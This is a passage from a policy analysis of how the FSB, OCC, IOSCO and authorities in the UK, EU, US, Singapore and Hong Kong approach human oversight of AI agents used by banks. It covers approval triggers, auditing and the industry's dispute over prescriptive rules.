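Much of the OCC's framework resembles the FSB's practice on human oversight. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the OCC describes human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop controls, two of the six forms on the FSB's list. The right level of human involvement may depend on an action's consequences, whether the bank can reverse it, and how many actions the system takes. The OCC also suggested that, before using an agent, a bank may document the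 circumstances that may require human review or suspension, which is close to an approval trigger.

The OCC (2026) judged risk by what a system may do rather than how advanced it is. It said, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. This approach sensibly corrects a weakness in the April guidance, which excluded agents because of their technology.

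The OCC tried to prevent examiners from treating the framework as a rulebook. According to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026), the OCC said that the framework sets no expectations for banks and that banks need not use it to assess themselves. Banks don't need a separate risk appetite for AI either. But Morrison Foerster observed that the framework shows what examiners may consider. A compliance officer who knows the likely questions has good reason to prepare answers, so some of the framework will probably become routine at American banks despite the disclaimers.

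### Standard setters, lawyers and auditors

Other international bodies can also bring similar ideas to supervisors. In May 2026 IOSCO, the securities regulators' organisation, published a toolkit for supervising AI in capital markets. IOSCO warned in the toolkit that agentic AI will have a profound impact, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026). The toolkit is more relevant to a bank's trading and investment businesses than to an agent that handles fee refunds.

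A securities regulator can use such a toolkit directly. For instance, it might ask a broker for records of every order an AI agent placed during a sharp fall in prices. The broker can't refuse on the grounds that the toolkit is voluntary, because the regulator's power to ask for records comes from national law.

GFMA quoted IOSCO's announcement that it would next study "emerging industry practices" in governance, disclosure, record-keeping and reporting. The FSB also drew its case studies from practices at financial firms, many of them large banks. When international bodies collect the largest firms' practices and supervisors use those collections to question other firms, a small bank can end up having to adopt the practices of a global bank, even if no official ever decides that the small bank needs them.

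Lawyers began to use the FSB's practices before the practices were final. In June 2026, Orrick (2026) passed on the FSB's encouragement to boards. In August, Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) told clients that the practices were likely to influence supervisors. It advised firms to consider comparing their governance with the practices, keeping a central inventory of AI and strengthening their management of third-party risk. Law firms earn money from such comparisons, so they have a reason to stress that new guidance matters. Still, if a bank makes the comparison and its AI agent later pays a criminal, a supervisor may ask what the bank did about the gaps its lawyers had found.

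Auditors and other independent assessors can go further by checking whether controls work. EthicAI, a British company that assesses how organisations manage AI, told the FSB that independent assessors can see a gap between what organisations attest to and what the assessors find. But "appropriate" human oversight is hard to audit, because assessors need something definite to check, such as a rule that a named employee must approve each payment above £10,000 before it leaves. If 5% of those payments lacked approval, a random sample of 60 would include at least one unapproved payment about 95% of the time (1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95). The FSB's preference for flexible wording therefore makes its guidance less useful to auditors, unless banks write specific rules themselves.

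### What five jurisdictions require

Authorities differ in how much force they give to human oversight and in whether they address agents directly.

| Jurisdiction | Main measures | Legal force | Position on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Senior managers regime for banks (2016); statement on model risk (in effect since May 2024) | The regime is law; the statement sets supervisory expectations | No separate rule, but a senior manager answers for the area that uses the agent |
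| EU | AI Act (2024), with high-risk duties from 2 December 2027 under a provisional deal of May 2026 | Law, with fines | Depends on the use, such as assessing a person's creditworthiness |
| US | Model-risk guidance (April 2026); OCC framework (November 2026) | Neither binds banks | The guidance excludes agents, and the OCC framework covers them |
| Singapore | Proposed guidelines on AI risk (November 2025) | Not law, but the authority can consider a firm's compliance when judging its risk | Covers agents |
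| Hong Kong | Two circulars on generative AI (August and November 2024) | Supervisory expectations | No separate rules for agents, but a person must review some outputs |

The UK relies mainly on personal responsibility. If a bank breaks a regulatory requirement, regulators can penalise the senior manager responsible for that part of the bank if they can show that the manager did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The law does not define reasonable steps for an AI agent, so the FSB guidance could matter in Britain even if no British authority adopts it. A head of payments who let an agent send large sums without approval would find it harder to call the danger unforeseeable after an international body had recommended approval triggers for that situation.

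Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, also has a statement on model risk with five principles. quintona notes in *Agent Risk Management* that the statement is not a framework for agents, although the authority considers its expectations relevant to AI used in modelling. One principle is independent validation, so a bank that applied the principles to an agent would need someone other than the agent's developers to test it. The British approach fits the view of the officials in Alexander's report, who put overall accountability ahead of checking each output.

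The EU's rules are much more detailed about the person doing the oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, interpret and override their output, and stop them. The Act also requires the firm using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements resemble the FSB's test of ability, authority and incentive, but the Act does not require an incentive, so a loan officer could meet every condition in it and still have a bonus that rewards fast approvals.

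Assessing an individual's creditworthiness counts as a high-risk use, but detecting financial fraud does not. An agent that scores mortgage applicants would therefore fall under Article 14, while one that pays a bakery's invoices would not. The size of the possible loss makes no difference, so an agent that can send £5 million of a company's money to a stranger may fall outside the article even though one that assesses a £500 personal loan is covered. A European bank that follows only the Act could leave some of its most dangerous agents with too little oversight, and the FSB's practices are more useful for those agents.

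The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and in May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states provisionally agreed to move the start to 2 December 2027. Their scope is also in dispute. GFMA cited a March 2026 opinion in which the European Central Bank asked the EU to exclude simple statistical methods, such as logistic regression, from the definition of high-risk AI because people can easily interpret them.

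EU data protection law gives borrowers some protection in the meantime. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone and that significantly affect a person, and where it allows them, it usually gives the person a right to human intervention. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. A bank therefore cannot avoid the law just by having an employee approve a decision that the score has already determined.

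Singapore's proposals are the closest to the FSB's, which is unsurprising because an official of the Monetary Authority of Singapore led the FSB's work. The authority proposed that financial institutions keep inventories of their AI, assess how material each use is, and apply controls, including human oversight, throughout a system's life. In January 2026, another Singaporean agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, published a voluntary framework for agents in all industries. It recommends defining checkpoints at which a person must approve an agent's action. FSB (2026) lists the agency as a respondent to the FSB's consultation.

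Hong Kong's authorities were more specific about when a person should check an output. In August 2024 the Hong Kong Monetary Authority told banks to keep a human in the loop during the early stage of using generative AI with customers. In November 2024 the Securities and Futures Commission classed investment advice, recommendations and research from language models as high-risk and told firms to have a person review the output before it reaches a client. Firms can easily understand and test this rule, but it is harder to apply to an agent that takes hundreds of steps before it produces anything for a client.

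A global bank could use one agent in all five places and face a different question in each. British supervisors would want to know which senior manager was responsible for the agent, while Hong Kong's would ask who reviewed its advice before a client saw it. The bank could meet most of these demands with one set of controls based on the strictest version of each. A single set would be simpler to run, but it would slow the agent in places where no authority had asked for the extra checks.

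### The dispute over prescriptive rules

The financial industry mostly liked the June draft but did not want it turned into rules. GFMA, whose members are the main trade associations for capital markets in Europe, Asia and the United States, asked the FSB to keep the practices based on principles, proportionate to risk and neutral between technologies. It also wanted firms to be able to use their existing risk frameworks instead of building separate ones for AI.

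GFMA worried most about the examples, and asked the FSB to present its case studies as illustrations rather than preferred ways to comply. It had the same concern about references to dedicated software for AI inventories and to several named cyber security frameworks. A small bank with 12 AI uses can list them on one spreadsheet, but it may end up buying inventory software if its examiner has just read about a global bank's system. The history of the 2011 model-risk guidance suggests this concern is reasonable.

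GFMA also argued that rigid requirements for particular technologies would soon be out of date. This is true of a rule that names a type of model or a testing tool, but less true of a rule that an agent must have a spending limit, which would still make sense if the technology changed.

Several respondents wanted firmer guidance. Better Markets thought the draft did not make clear what firms should do. MSP Advisory and Ekrem N wanted firms to write down limits, triggers and responsible people in advance.

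Certavixx Technologies proposed making controls firmer by basing them on the authority a bank gives a system, the harm the system could do, whether the bank could reverse that harm, what the system connects to and how fast a problem could spread, rather than on the technology. It gave the example of one model that a bank uses to draft research summaries, recommend credit decisions to an underwriter and make payments for its treasury. A rule based on the technology would treat all three uses alike. Certavixx considered the FSB's approval checkpoints, dual authorisation and kill switches among the strongest parts of the draft.

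GFMA's own position is closer to this than its warnings suggest. It asked for descriptions of agent controls that are concrete enough to help firms, and it wanted controls to match what an agent can do. It also said that the FSB should judge human oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists. That standard is demanding because a bank would have to measure how many errors its reviewers catch, rather than just produce a flow chart that includes a review step. GFMA's members should expect supervisors who judge them this way to ask for those measurements.

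The final guidance, as The Express Tribune and DIGIT describe it, gives something to both sides:

| Point in dispute | What the industry wanted | What others wanted | Final guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force of the practices | Flexible principles | Clearer expectations of firms | Voluntary and flexible, which favours the industry |
| Human approval of agents' actions | No human oversight of every use | Limits and triggers set in advance | Clear triggers based on risk, which mostly favours the others |
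| Low-risk uses and small firms | Lighter controls | Strict limits mainly for the most material uses | Lighter controls may be appropriate, which suits both |
| "Synthetic employees" | Removal | No common position | Removed, as the industry asked |
| Reliance on a few AI providers | Treat it as a risk to the whole system, not one for each firm to manage | Attention to failures that reach many firms at once | Firms should consider supply-chain concentration, which goes against the industry |

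The industry kept the guidance voluntary but made some concessions on its content. The most important is the approval trigger, because an examiner or auditor can ask to see one. However, a bank can call a trigger "clear" without setting a numerical threshold or naming the person who must respond. A national authority could make this recommendation testable by requiring both, while letting each bank choose its own threshold.

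Both sides, GFMA and Better Markets, welcomed the FSB's observation that failing to adopt AI can itself create risk, and Better Markets mentioned the monitoring of fraud and financial crime. If new approval rules delayed a bank's fraud-monitoring agent by six months, criminals would have six more months to exploit the old system. The authority that set the rules should count those losses as a cost of them.

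### Responses since publication

Public reaction to the final guidance has been sparse. The Bank of Japan posted a notice of the report on its website on 16 October, which alerts Japanese banks to it but does not require anything of them. No individual bank is known to have publicly committed to following the final practices, and the G20 is not known to have decided to do more than receive them.

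The OCC's framework came out less than three weeks after the FSB's guidance and covers much of the same ground. The overlap more likely reflects a common view among regulators than a response to the FSB, especially since American officials helped to write the FSB's practices. The OCC linked its support for AI adoption to the executive order, and it probably started writing the framework's sixteen components on AI risk before the FSB published its guidance. Preparing the document with AI may have saved time, though a person reviewed, edited and approved it.

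Seven weeks is also too short to judge whether national authorities will adopt the guidance. The Federal Reserve took 13 months to turn the FSB's loss-absorbing standard into an American rule, even though that standard specified a number. The FSB said it would keep monitoring developments and update the practices as the technology changes, according to DIGIT. An authority that waits for the next version avoids writing rules that soon become outdated, but its banks may have given agents access to payments by then. It could start with a smaller step, such as having its examiners ask each bank for the list of actions its agents cannot take without approval.
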